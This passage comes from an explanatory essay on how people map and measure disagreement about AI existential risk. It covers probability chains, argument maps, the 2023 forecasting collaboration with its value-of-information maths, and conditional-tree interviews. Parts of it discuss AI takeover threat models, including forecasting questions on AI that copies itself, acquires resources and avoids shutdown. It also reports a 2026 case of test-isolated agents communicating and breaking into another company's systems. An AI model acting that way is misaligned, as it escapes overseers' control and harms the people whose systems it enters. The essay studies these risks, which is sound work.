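| Viktor | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.4% |

Viktor's *b* lowers Iris's estimate more than his *a* does, so *b* is the stronger crux. The reverse test gives the same result, since Iris's *b* would raise Viktor's estimate to 4% and her *a* would raise it only to 2%. Their overall estimates differ by a factor of 50 because their values for *b* differ by a factor of ten and their values for *a* by a factor of five.

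Percentage points would make this harder to see. Swapping in Viktor's *b* lowers Iris's estimate by 18 points and swapping in his *a* lowers it by 16, so the two look almost equally important. These reductions add up to 34 points, more than the 19.6 points between Iris and Viktor, because the two swaps remove much of the same risk.

Iris and Viktor can use the calculation to choose which question to discuss, but they may not be able to settle it. If the only good evidence about *b* would come from an attempted takeover, they might learn more by studying *a*.

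### Where this fails, and how the mapmakers reply

Iris and Viktor could do this because they agreed on the chain. Some of Carlsmith's reviewers were reluctant to divide the problem his way, and *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* leaves their totals blank. A median of the remaining answers excludes these reviewers, although their disagreement with Carlsmith may be the most basic.

Carlsmith lists what has to go wrong for AI to cause a catastrophe, but Nate Soares, who moderated the MIRI conversations, would start from the many things he thinks have to go right for humanity to survive. A perfectly consistent person would get the same answer both ways, but people often aren't consistent. Someone might say "80%" whenever a step sounds fairly likely. If she considers six steps that all have to happen for AI to destroy us, she gets a 26% chance of catastrophe (0.8⁶). If she considers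 six steps that all have to happen for us to survive, she gets a 26% chance of survival, and so a 74% chance of catastrophe.

The MTAIR team replies that people should be uncertain about the framing too. It suggests building a model of each kind and comparing them, though it had built only the Carlsmith model. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* still describes both the structure of the scenarios and the numbers as contested.

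The framing can also mislead anyone who reports a median. When the MTAIR team replaced each of Carlsmith's estimates with a spread of possible values, the median risk fell from 5% to about 0.75% as the spreads widened, so greater uncertainty made the world look safer. The mean hardly moved, because a few very high values balanced the many low ones, and the team argues that the mean is the right measure of how likely a catastrophe is. With Soares's framing, wider spreads would raise the median risk instead.

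A chain can also mislead people when its claims depend on each other. Viktor might give low values for both *a* and *b* because he thinks AI systems will remain tools. If he changed his mind about that, both numbers would rise, and his overall estimate might go from 0.4% to 20%. His real crux would then be whether AI systems will remain tools, which isn't a claim in the chain. Changing one number at a time produces a view that Viktor may never have heard anyone express, that AI will rarely attempt a takeover but has an even chance of succeeding when it does.

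Dependence can make the total wrong as well. Suppose Iris thinks AI is equally likely to be hard to control, in which case *a* and *b* are both 0.9, or easy to control, in which case both are 0.1. Each number averages 0.5, and 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25. But the average of the two products is (0.81 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.41, so her overall risk should be about 33% instead of 20%. The difference of 0.16 is the covariance, which measures how far the two numbers rise and fall together:

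average of *ab* = (average of *a*) × (average of *b*) + covariance

Iris could have avoided the mistake by remembering that *b* applies only if an AI has tried to take over. An attempt would be a sign that AI is hard to control, so she should have raised *b* to 0.82.

The MTAIR team says that the covariances in Carlsmith's chain probably aren't zero, but its numerical model treats them as zero. The larger map handles Viktor's case better because it has separate boxes for background questions, such as whether AI will behave like an agent, but it doesn't have the numbers.

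Omitting a route to disaster affects low estimates most. Suppose Iris and Viktor learn of another route, independent of the first, and both give it a 3% chance. Iris's total rises from 20% to about 22%, while Viktor's rises from 0.4% to about 3.4%. The ratio between their estimates falls from 50 to less than seven, although neither has changed a number in the original chain.

Participants in a workshop on the MTAIR model raised this problem. They thought its focus on AI systems seeking power leaves out catastrophes that no person or AI system intends, in which rapid changes in technology and society get out of hand. A commenter on the 2019 diagram had likewise asked about people misusing AI. One of the two mapmakers replied that they had chosen their scope partly out of personal interest, and that he suspected there was too little writing on misuse to map.

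The later model partly makes up for missing routes by letting users add general considerations, such as how often past predictions of disaster were wrong, and decide how much weight to give them against Carlsmith's chain. This may improve the overall estimate, but it won't show which route is missing.

Argument maps also attribute views to people who may disagree with how they are described. Cottier and Shah associate one of their hypotheses, that a catastrophic failure would be very hard to foresee, mostly with MIRI. Their main safeguard was to show drafts to eight people with different views, including Richard Ngo and Eric Drexler, who had developed the idea of AI services. The MTAIR team admitted from the start that parts of its model were wrong. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the page that introduces the series, treats readers' comments as a form of expert elicitation.

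That is an honest way to work, but it probably misses people who think the whole approach is misguided. The first five posts drew only about 20 comments on one of the forums where they appeared. Conditional trees, a later method, avoid some of this problem by starting from interviews with experts.

Some people doubt that breaking a question into steps improves the final estimate. A commenter on *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, which concerns AI-assisted cyberattacks, guesses that asking security experts directly about the damage would work better than modelling each stage of an attack. This may well be true, but Iris and Viktor would learn from direct answers only that their estimates differ by a factor of 50, which they already know.

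### Maps that software draws from texts

Mapping an argument by hand can take days. A 2025 thesis, *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, presents AMTAIR, a program that uses language models to do it in minutes. In the first stage, the language model identifies claims and phrases that link them, such as "leads to" or "depends on". A person can check the resulting map before the second stage, in which the language model extracts probabilities. It uses numbers where the text gives them and otherwise has to convert words such as "likely" into numbers.

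Most writers leave out some probabilities. *AMTAIR*, the chapter on the program's design, describes filling these gaps with values that assume as little as possible. A yes-or-no claim gets 50% if nothing else is known about it. The thesis calls this conservative, but a chain of three such claims would have a probability of 12.5% whether the writer thought them nearly certain or absurd.

To check the method, two people independently mapped a paper on how near-term AI could contribute to existential risk. Each took four to six hours, while AMTAIR took less than two minutes. The two human maps had nearly the same structure, but their probabilities differed by up to 30 percentage points. For example, according to the thesis, reasonable readers could take the paper's claim that AI "may intensify cyber warfare" to mean anything from 40% to 70%. If two readers differed this much on each of four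 steps in a chain, one would end up at 2.6% and the other at 24%.

This comparison shows how well people agree with each other, not how well AMTAIR agrees with them. The thesis reports that AMTAIR found the main steps in Carlsmith's argument and that its probabilities fell within the range of human readings, but the thesis gives no score for either result. The second result may also mean little, because a wide range is easy to fall within.

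The thesis says that comprehensive validation "remains future work", and its summary of results describes what such a test "would likely reveal". It mentions 70–80% accuracy on structure as a level at which the program might be useful, not as a measured result. It does not report asking Carlsmith or the other writers whether the maps matched what they meant, which would be a natural test for a method that claims to recover people's reasons.

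The chapter *Discussion* gives the example of a writer who says that alignment is possible with current methods, but that economic pressure makes technical solutions insufficient. AMTAIR might extract both claims but miss that the second limits the first. A reader of the map would then mistake the writer for an optimist about alignment who also has views on economics. *Why They Disagree* (2025) applies machine extraction to what people say about AI risk.

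For now, software like this seems better suited to comparing the structure of many arguments than to calculating anything from them.

### Do maps change their readers?

None of these projects reports testing whether its map changed anyone's beliefs about AI, so the best evidence comes from other subjects. In *Short Report on Initial Polarization/Argument Visualization Study* (2018), Cullen and Sharma tested an argument for building a wall on the US-Mexico border. They recruited people through Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, because most of its users lean liberal and they wanted readers who were inclined to reject the conclusion.

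Participants first said how much they supported the wall, how happy the idea made them, and how morally bad they thought people on the other side were. They then read an argument either as prose or as a map that used colours, lines and shapes to show the argument's structure. Both versions had the same content, and a quiz with a cash bonus encouraged careful reading.

Opponents of the wall judged the argument 0.63 standard deviations more intelligent when they saw it as a map rather than as prose (95% confidence interval 0.20 to 1.1). In the prose group, people who already supported the wall thought much better of the argument than opponents did, but this link between prior attitude and judgement disappeared in the map group.

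Their attitudes to the wall changed much less. On a seven-point scale, opponents' support rose by an average of 0.28 points after the map and 0.06 after the prose. The difference was 0.42 standard deviations, but the confidence interval reached zero. Opponents also became slightly happier about the wall after the map (up 0.21) and slightly less happy after the prose (down 0.12), and this difference was clearer. Still, someone whose support rises from 2 to 2.28 remains firmly opposed. *Comparing the Emotional Impact of Thematic Versus Episodic Framing in Visualization Text* (2026) reports a related experiment in which changing the wording around a chart strongly affected readers' emotions but had no direct effect on their views about gun control.

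To test whether the result arose simply because maps look clever, Cullen and Sharma moved the claims around until the diagram no longer contained an argument. Opponents again rated it well below supporters did, at 3.6 against 4.8, so an impressive layout alone doesn't seem to explain the result. But the ratings for the scrambled diagram didn't differ significantly from those for the prose, which did contain an argument. Either many people who read the prose hadn't followed it, or the ratings are a rather crude measure of what people understood.

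This was a pilot study, and the researchers planned to repeat it with other arguments. They measured attitudes immediately afterwards, so we don't know whether the small changes lasted. Some of the most striking results also come from subgroups. For instance, opponents who saw the map thought less badly of the wall's supporters, but only if they had scored low on a test of reflective thinking.

A higher rating from opponents isn't always a fairer one, either. If the argument for the wall was poor, the opponents who read the prose may have judged it correctly. People can also judge an argument fairly without accepting its conclusion. Viktor might study a map of Iris's reasoning, find it far more careful than he expected, and keep his *b* at 0.05 because he still thinks people would stop the AI.

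Testing whether maps improve judgement requires questions with right answers. In *Graphionale*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2026) gave 204 people reasoning problems along with an AI system's answer and its explanation, shown either as text or as an argument map. On verbal problems, people with the map were better at trusting the AI when it was right and doubting it when it was wrong, but they found the map more tiring and less satisfying than the text. On visual problems both findings were reversed, and people preferred the map even though it made their judgement worse.

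Arguments about AI risk are mostly verbal, so this result is mildly encouraging for mapmakers. The result also means that readers' praise for a map is poor evidence that it helped them. The benefit on verbal problems was greater for harder questions and for more analytical people, as MTAIR's readers probably are. But the participants were deciding whether to trust an answer to a puzzle, and had no long-held opinion to defend.

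Size may be a more practical obstacle. Before the experiment, Wang and colleagues asked ten people to try an early version of their maps, and several complained about too much reading or too many boxes. One suggested three or four layers with three to five boxes in each, or at most 20 boxes. The MTAIR model of Carlsmith's argument has about 150 objects and covers only catastrophes caused by power-seeking AI.

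## The 2023 adversarial collaboration between concerned and skeptical forecasters

An argument map can show how claims fit together without showing how much each matters to a particular person. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were much less worried to look for the questions whose answers would most change their minds. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues call the project an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents show that they can state each other's views fairly and agree in advance what evidence should change their own. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that scientists who have tried this in other fields rarely abandon their original theories.

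### The 2022 tournament

The institute had already tried getting forecasters to persuade each other. From June to October 2022, its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament asked 169 superforecasters and experts to forecast the dangers to humanity from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The organisers rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger says that people in policy debates rely on forecasts of these dangers but rarely state them, and that he wanted to make those forecasts visible.

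By the end, experts put the chance of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 3% and superforecasters put it at 0.38%, although the two groups often agreed about what AI would do in the next few years. Some readers blamed the tournament for the gap. The blogger Scott Alexander suspected that many participants had never properly encountered the arguments about AI extinction, and that they couldn't absorb them in a couple of months while also working on a dozen other questions. Peter McCluskey, who took part, hadn't noticed anyone with substantial expertise in machine learning.

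In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute scored the participants on 38 short-term questions whose answers were known by then. Superforecasters and experts did about equally well, and both did much better than educated members of the public. Both also underestimated AI progress. AI won a gold medal at the mathematical olympiad in 2025, which superforecasters had expected to happen in 2035 and experts in 2030.

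These scores give no reason to trust one group over the other on short-term questions. They are much less useful for judging extinction forecasts, because 3% and 0.38% will both seem reasonable for as long as humanity survives. Whether the error about AI progress favours the more worried group depends on why the others were less worried. Someone who expects powerful AI this century but doubts that it would kill everyone can accept that it is coming sooner and still give a low probability of extinction.

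### How the 2023 project worked

The follow-up was smaller and more intensive. The organisers chose skeptics who had put the chance of human extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament and had explained their forecasts well. Nine of the skeptics were superforecasters and two were experts. The concerned group consisted of AI safety researchers and generalists who knew a lot about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, recommended many of them. The organisers expected the concerned group's forecasts to be above 10%, though three members started at 10% or lower.

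All participants forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse beginning by 2100 that kept either the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. An AI takeover that left most people alive and well would not count.

Skeptics first read essays arguing for taking AI risk seriously, and most attended question sessions with experts from DeepMind, Open Philanthropy and a British government research agency. All participants argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each also had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. Moderators joined about 35 of these calls.

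The participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes, and also considered some from the institute's separate work on conditional trees. The organisers turned the most promising into 37 questions. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 of them and studied the other four for about an hour. All but one of the questions would have an answer by 2030.

### What happened to the forecasts

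The concerned group's median fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's median was still about 170 times the skeptics', down from 250 times. The individual forecasts show that even this small convergence is weak evidence of persuasion.

Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them. Three of the six said the response to AI from governments and the public had encouraged them. GPT-4 had come out in March, and leading figures in the field signed a public statement on extinction risk during the project. One of the three went from 60% to 30%. Another, the group's median forecaster, went from 25% to 20%. If these three had kept their original forecasts, the group's median would have stayed at 25%.

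The most worried participant lowered their probability of catastrophe, as the project defined it, from 65% to 55%, partly because the forum discussions had drawn attention to futures in which AI takes over without killing everyone. This participant might not have become any more optimistic about keeping control of AI.

Five skeptics raised their forecasts, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error. The skeptics' mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, so whether they moved towards the other group depends on which average we use. One skeptic doubled a forecast only because most people's were higher, the kind of conformity that worries critics of Delphi studies.

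Another skeptic, who had started at one in a hundred million, saw about a 50% chance of changing the forecast within seven years and thought any change would almost certainly be upwards. The skeptic noticed that this was inconsistent, since a forecast should already reflect any increase the forecaster expects, and raised it tenfold. They later raised it again with, by their own account, "very little in the way of logic".

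### Did the groups understand each other?

Rosenberg and colleagues tested four explanations for the disagreement. One was that the two sides hadn't engaged with each other's arguments long enough to understand them. But the median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31, much more time than most people who argue about AI spend listening to the other side.

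At the end, the organisers asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and the two groups gave similar lists. Both said skeptics think that killing everybody is hard, that many things would have to go wrong, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. They said concerned people think that AI is advancing fast, that nobody knows how to align it, and that competition will make companies careless.

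A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed an exception. The concerned group's list began with the argument that many things have to go right for humanity to survive, but the skeptics' version left this out. The omission may be important because Nate Soares prefers this framing to Carlsmith's chain of steps.

The organisers themselves judged how well participants had summarised the other side's arguments. They didn't ask participants whether the other side had described them fairly, and some participants complained that the other side had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues call their evidence against misunderstanding as the cause of the disagreement "moderate" in the paper's summary and "strong" in its conclusion. "Moderate" seems right, since it is easier to list an opponent's arguments than to predict how they would answer a new question.

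### Measuring a crux

Another explanation was that the groups expected different things to happen by 2030. To test it, Rosenberg and colleagues needed to measure how much a question matters. They call the disputed question U (will AI cause an existential catastrophe by 2100?) and the possible crux C. Participants forecast the probability of U, of C, and of U if C happens. The organisers could then calculate the forecast of U if C doesn't happen, because the two conditional forecasts, weighted by how likely C is to happen or not, must average to the forecast of U.

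The value of information (VOI) is how far one person expects the answer to C to move their forecast of U:

VOI = P(C) × D(P(U if C), P(U)) + P(not C) × D(P(U if not C), P(U))

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the distance between a new forecast *q* and an old forecast *p*:

D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*))

Forecasters are often scored by the logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened. D is the expected improvement in that score from switching from *p* to *q*, if *q* is right. Rosenberg and colleagues prefer it to the simple difference between *p* and *q* because they think a move from 0.1% to 0.2% often matters more than one from 15% to 18%.

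The value of discrimination (VOD) is how much closer two people should expect to be once they know the answer. Their disagreement is D measured in both directions and added together:

VOD = disagreement now − (*w* × disagreement if C + (1 − *w*) × disagreement if not C)

The weight *w* is a compromise between their two forecasts of C, calculated by multiplying their odds, taking the square root, and converting the result back into a probability. Learning the answer should narrow their disagreement if the VOD is positive and widen it if the VOD is negative.

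In an invented example, Nadia is concerned, Hugo is skeptical, and C is whether an AI system will copy itself onto outside computers without permission by 2030.

| | Nadia | Hugo | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of catastrophe now | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Chance that C happens | 30% | 10% | |
| Risk if C happens | 30% | 4% | 26 points |
| Risk if C doesn't happen | 15.7% | 0.67% | 15 points |

With base-10 logarithms, which match the examples in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Nadia's VOI is 0.3 × 0.0122 + 0.7 × 0.0027, or about 0.0055, and Hugo's is about 0.0014. But Hugo has less to learn, since he is already nearly certain that there will be no catastrophe. An oracle that told them whether the catastrophe will happen would have a VOI of 0.217 for Nadia and 0.024 for Hugo. The VOI of the question about copying is therefore 2.5% of the oracle's for Nadia and 5.6% for Hugo.

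By Nadia's odds, the gap between their forecasts should shrink on average from 19 points to 18.3 (0.3 × 26 + 0.7 × 15), because she expects Hugo's forecast to rise to an average of 1.7%. By Hugo's odds, the gap should shrink to 16.1 points, because he expects Nadia's forecast to fall to an average of 17.1%. Neither can expect their own forecast to rise or fall on average, since they would then have to change it today.

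If the concerned and skeptical forecasters had agreed on how likely C was, neither group could have expected the gap in percentage points to shrink. So they must disagree about the answer to any question that either group expects to narrow this gap, as in double crux.

With their compromise forecast of about 18% for C, the expected gap is 17 points, 11% less than now. Their VOD is 0.040, or 15% of their present disagreement. The two percentages differ because D also depends on the ratio between the forecasts. If C happens, the gap grows to 26 points, but the ratio of Nadia's forecast to Hugo's falls from 20 to 7.5.

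### The strongest cruxes

The table gives each group's median forecasts for some of the real questions. Each figure is a separate median, so a row doesn't describe any one person.

| By 2030 | Chance (concerned / skeptics) | Concerned group's risk (if yes / if no) | Skeptics' risk (if yes / if no) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
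| The median superforecaster from the tournament puts the risk at 5% or more | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1.00% / 0.02% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.20% / 0.12% |
| Evaluators find that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 23% | 1.00% / 0.10% |
| AI solves one of a list of famous mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 24% | 0.12% / 0.10% |
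| The US economy grows by an average of 4% a year | 25% / 10% | 25% / 25% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

Of the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for each group was whether people like them had changed their minds. If three of a group of five alignment researchers that includes Christiano, Ngo, Shah and Soares became much less worried, the concerned group would too, but the median skeptic wouldn't move at all. Rosenberg and colleagues think participants were probably assuming that people they trust would change their minds only for a good reason, not promising to follow the crowd.

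This shows whom each group trusts, but it does little to help resolve the disagreement because it leaves out what the good reason would be. It could also drive the groups further apart. The researchers probably won't halve their estimates, and if they don't, the concerned group will become more worried while the skeptics' views stay the same.

The groups' other leading cruxes also differed. Concerned participants focused on whether the alignment problem would be solved in theory, while skeptics focused on whether anyone would develop technology capable of killing everybody. An experiment that resolved one group's main uncertainty might therefore not change the other group's views.

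Six questions had no value for the median person in either group, including whether the US would require tests of AI systems before release and whether its economy would grow by 4% a year. The topics may still be relevant. One of the six was whether researchers would publish at least four examples of AI systems pursuing subgoals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources. Both groups thought this tendency mattered a great deal, but one concerned participant said such examples were too easy to produce to be worth much.

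VOI also gives little weight to dramatic events that people consider unlikely. If AI caused two disasters, the second much deadlier than the first, the median skeptic's forecast would rise from 0.1% to 1.3%. But the skeptics gave this sequence only about a 0.25% chance, so they expected to learn very little from finding out whether it happened. It could still count as a crux in double crux, which doesn't account for how likely an event is.

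### Why the best question closes only 5% of the gap

The question about AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown brought the groups closer together than any other question. The question refers to METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals. Some version of it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant.

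The typical pair were Blake, a skeptic at 0.2%, and Yael, a concerned forecaster at 22.9% (both names are aliases). If evaluators found these abilities, Blake would rise to 0.22% and Yael to 30.5%, so they would be further apart. If evaluators didn't, Yael would fall to 19.4% and Blake would hardly move. Their compromise forecast for such a finding was about 22%, so the gap between them should shrink from 22.7 points to about 21.7. Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at 5.35% because they measure disagreement with D instead of percentage points.

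Most of the convergence this question produces comes from concerned forecasters like Yael, who would become a little less worried in the likelier case that nothing alarming turns up. The skeptics would become much more worried if the abilities did appear, but they thought this very unlikely.

Mathematics also limits how much skeptics can expect to change their forecasts. A skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently see more than a 10% chance of ever raising that estimate to 1%, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. Only a small part of the period to 2100 will have passed by 2030. Rosenberg and colleagues add that if a single question could settle most of a disagreement this large, the two sides would probably disagree less already.

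Several questions together might narrow the disagreement more than any single question. Nobody asked participants how their forecasts would change if, say, AI learned to copy itself and began to rewrite its own software. We can't add the separate effects, because an AI that could do one would be more likely to do the other.

Participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. Five concerned participants would have raised their forecasts by 5 to 20 percentage points, but one participant, called Ume, would have dropped from 60% to 3%. Ume argued that testers would be foolish to give a dangerous system the chance to show these abilities, and that if a system did show them and we survived, it was probably on our side.

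If the concerned group were right about how likely the finding was, the skeptics would learn about 120 times as much as they expected to.

### How events in 2026 bear on the questions

The question resolves yes if METR or a similar project concludes that leading AI models can make workable plans to copy themselves, obtain the resources they need, and resist attempts to shut them down outside a controlled environment. The project must show this in the real world or a close simulation, but it can set its own standard for how well the models must do.

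AI agents have since done some of what worried the concerned group. In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated for a test communicated with one another and broke into another company's systems, and METR investigated. This makes it harder to argue that such behaviour is only theoretical. But the incident alone doesn't show whether agents could keep running on a computer they had broken into while people tried to switch them off.

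The question's wording may cause problems before 2030. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary was confused by some of the criteria and pointed out that one could be far harder to meet than the rest, because the largest models need specialised hardware that a team of human engineers would have to set up. Blake had the opposite worry, that a safety organisation might pressure a model into behaving badly under artificial conditions and then count that as a yes. If that happened, the skeptics would have little reason to change their forecasts.

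The question of whether AI will be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of Hilbert's unsolved problems or one of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems is much closer to an answer. The Riemann hypothesis is on both of the last two lists, and in November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic released a proof found with the company's AI. A panel still has to decide whether the key ideas came from the AI, but this seems to be the kind of result the question was meant to cover.

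The skeptics had given this a 20% chance, and the concerned group 10%. According to their conditional forecasts, it should raise the median skeptic's risk estimate from 0.10% to just 0.12% and make the median concerned participant slightly less worried. So a major achievement in AI was not much of a crux for these two groups. But they made these forecasts in about ten minutes and might react differently now that it has happened.

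### Agreement over a thousand years

The groups' answers were much closer when the organisers asked about the long run. They agreed that powerful AI, meaning AI that outperforms humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, would probably arrive by 2100, but disagreed about what would follow. The median concerned participant said AI would replace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median skeptic said 2450 and three skeptics said never.

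Skeptics expected this delay of centuries partly because they thought some important tasks would still need people and robots would improve more slowly than software. They also put a 20% chance on humanity developing powerful AI by 2100 and then not using it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group.

A participant suggested asking about a broader set of bad outcomes, including extinction, a halving of the population, and a fall in the typical country's life satisfaction to below 4 out of 10 (it was about 5.7 at the time).

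| Chance that AI causes at least one of these | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next thousand years | 40% | 30% |

The rows are separate medians, so they don't have to add up. 80,000 Hours concluded from this that even some skeptics see a real chance of catastrophe within a thousand years. That is fair, and several skeptics said they found their own forecasts worryingly high. But this question covered more time and also included milder disasters, so we can't tell how much of the agreement comes from each change.

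The groups' disagreement depended on the type of disaster. Skeptics gave a 4% chance that people would use AI to make life miserable by 2100, for example through mass surveillance, which was higher than the concerned group's 2%. But they gave a 0.02% chance that AI would deliberately cause extinction by then, compared with the concerned group's 12%. The gap remained when the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years (medians of 1% for skeptics and 32% for the concerned group), so the dispute isn't only about whether a few people would survive in remote places.

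If the two groups disagree mostly about timing, they might want similar policies, since research on keeping AI safe would be useful in either case. They would still disagree about how urgent that research is, because someone who expects humans to lose control in 2045 can't wait for better evidence the way someone who expects it in 2450 can.

The organisers also asked about a sign of rapid change: whether the world economy would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2070. The concerned group gave this a 43% chance and the skeptics 2%, and every concerned forecaster thought it more likely than any skeptic did. Ten of the 22 participants thought such growth would be a sign of greater danger, while eight thought it would show that people had learned to control powerful AI. People who agree that AI will cause explosive growth may therefore still disagree about whether that would be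 a good sign.

### Different worldviews

The last explanation was that the groups disagree about more than AI. Skeptics trusted long theoretical arguments less and tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, whereas concerned participants tended to start from what happened to other large mammals when humans arrived. Both agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. Skeptics thought it was that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while concerned participants thought it was that humans would survive alongside something much smarter than they are.

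This explanation fits the results well, but the evidence for it comes from what people wrote about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary objected that we can't call trust in long arguments a worldview until we know whether the concerned group applies it to other subjects. If they trust such arguments only when the topic is AI, they could be engaging in special pleading. Another commenter suggested that the difference comes from the positions being argued. Anyone who predicts something unprecedented has to explain why the future will differ from the past, while their opponents can point to the past.

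The institute would like to test this on other debates. It could, for instance, ask the same 22 people about the long-term effects of genetic engineering. If the concerned participants again gave more weight to theory, the worldview explanation would look much stronger.

### How far to trust the results

With 11 people in each group, a few unusual participants could change the results. Rosenberg and colleagues checked this by repeatedly drawing new groups of 11 at random from the originals, so that some people appeared more than once and others not at all. A few of the concerned group's top cruxes stayed near the top. Most of the skeptics' ranking was noise, apart from the top few questions.

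The organisers had also picked people who disagreed strongly and argued well. That is sensible in a search for the best arguments, but the results may not apply to the many researchers with views in between, who might be easier to persuade.

The study also had no comparison group. Rosenberg and colleagues partly make up for this by publishing each person's reasons for changing their forecast, which is how we know that the news influenced those changes so much. But people don't always know what changed their minds.

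The skeptics put in more effort than the concerned forecasters. The organisers explain that everyone could choose how much to work, and that the skeptics had extra reading and sessions with experts and chose to spend longer on their forecasts. The study is therefore a better test of whether skeptics will change their minds when they hear the case for danger than of the reverse. The skeptics' median forecast moved by 0.02 percentage points after 80 hours of work.

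One commenter considered this very bad news for the concerned side. If an argument can't persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records, the commenter reasoned, it is probably too weak to overcome the general rule that long arguments about the future turn out wrong. The tournament's scores weaken this objection a little, since superforecasters did no better than experts on the short-term questions. Most evidence of their skill also comes from questions about the next year or two. Still, the concerned side can no longer easily claim that skeptics just haven't heard the arguments.

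The biggest doubt concerns the conditional forecasts, on which all the VOI and VOD figures depend. The organisers dropped only about 2% of them as logically impossible or too implausible, but passing that check doesn't make a forecast meaningful. When concerned participants spent ten minutes on the question about two AI disasters, their median forecast of the risk if it happened was 37%. When they spent an hour on it, the median was 17%, below where they had started, and individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%. The data the institute released in *adversarial-collab* also show that some people's overall forecast of catastrophe changed from one crux to the next.

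People may also be wrong about how events will change their forecasts. Concerned participants often said that new AI policies would barely affect theirs. Yet three concerned participants later lowered their forecasts, one by half, because governments had started to pay attention to AI. In 2030 the institute could ask the same 22 people for new forecasts and compare the actual changes with those they predicted in 2023.

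## Conditional trees: interviews that turn experts' reasoning into forecasting questions

A conditional tree needs only an expert and an interviewer, whereas people in the 2023 collaboration looked for their cruxes by arguing with opponents. The tree sets out a few events that could happen on the way to a distant outcome, and shows how the expert's forecast of the outcome would change after each one. Unlike most boxes in an argument map, the events have dates, so people can later check whether they happened. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) explains how the Forecasting Research Institute used the method to find early signs of AI-caused extinction.

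### From an interview to a question

The team interviewed 21 AI experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. The interviewer first asked how likely AI is to cause human extinction by 2100, defined as fewer than 5,000 people remaining. The interviewer then asked what could happen by 2030 that would raise this estimate the most. Interviewees could name only events they considered at least 10% likely. They chose their best idea, or combined several, and gave a new estimate of extinction risk assuming it had happened. The interview then moved on to 2050 and 2070. People who expected powerful AI soon could pick earlier dates, and some who started with a very high estimate looked for events that would lower it instead.

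In one interviewee's path, AI systems shut many people out of some important part of life by 2030, for example through a blacklist, and the authorities respond badly. By 2050, AI systems that control things in the physical world have killed people, and the response is again weak. By 2070, there is still no aligned AGI.

Question writers then made each event precise. The answer to the first is yes if AI systems in any country do at least one of five things by 2030, such as cutting 1% of the population off from their money for a year or stopping 5% of voting-age citizens in a democracy from taking part in a national election. The writers also adjusted events that seemed almost certain or impossible, because forecasters learn little from questions whose answers they already expect. The writers ended up with 75 questions.

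The interviewee had specified a bad response to the blacklist, but the finished question omits it. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary later asked why experts seemed to think extinction more than twice as likely after such a scandal as without one, since the scandal might frighten governments into acting. This is a good objection to the finished question, but a weaker one to the interviewee's original worry, in which the authorities have already failed to act.

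### One branch with its numbers

Eight superforecasters, all veterans of the 2023 collaboration who put the risk below 1%, judged the questions. They spent about a minute on each of the 75 and about 20 minutes on each question in a shortlist. Seven of them later considered four questions together and gave forecasts for all 16 combinations of yes and no. A simplified version of their tree uses two of the four:

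- By 2030, most of a panel of biologists thinks that a pathogen able to threaten human extinction will be possible within 70 years, and at least 30% think it could cost less than $5 million.
- By 2050, AI systems kill more than a million people without any human intending it, and the world does little to prevent a repeat.

| | Chance of this | Risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | 0.94% |
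| Both events happen | 2.82% | 6.21% |
| At least one doesn't happen | 97.18% | about 0.79% |

The last row follows from the other two, because the branch forecasts, weighted by probability, must average to the initial estimate. The branch where both events happen is unlikely, but it contributes 2.82% × 6.21% = 0.18 percentage points, almost a fifth of the total risk. If neither event happens, the superforecasters' estimate roughly halves.

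These are averages of seven people's estimates, and one person put the risk at 4.2%. That estimate alone accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the 0.94% average, so the average is a poor guide to what a typical member of the group believes.

### What "nine times as informative" means

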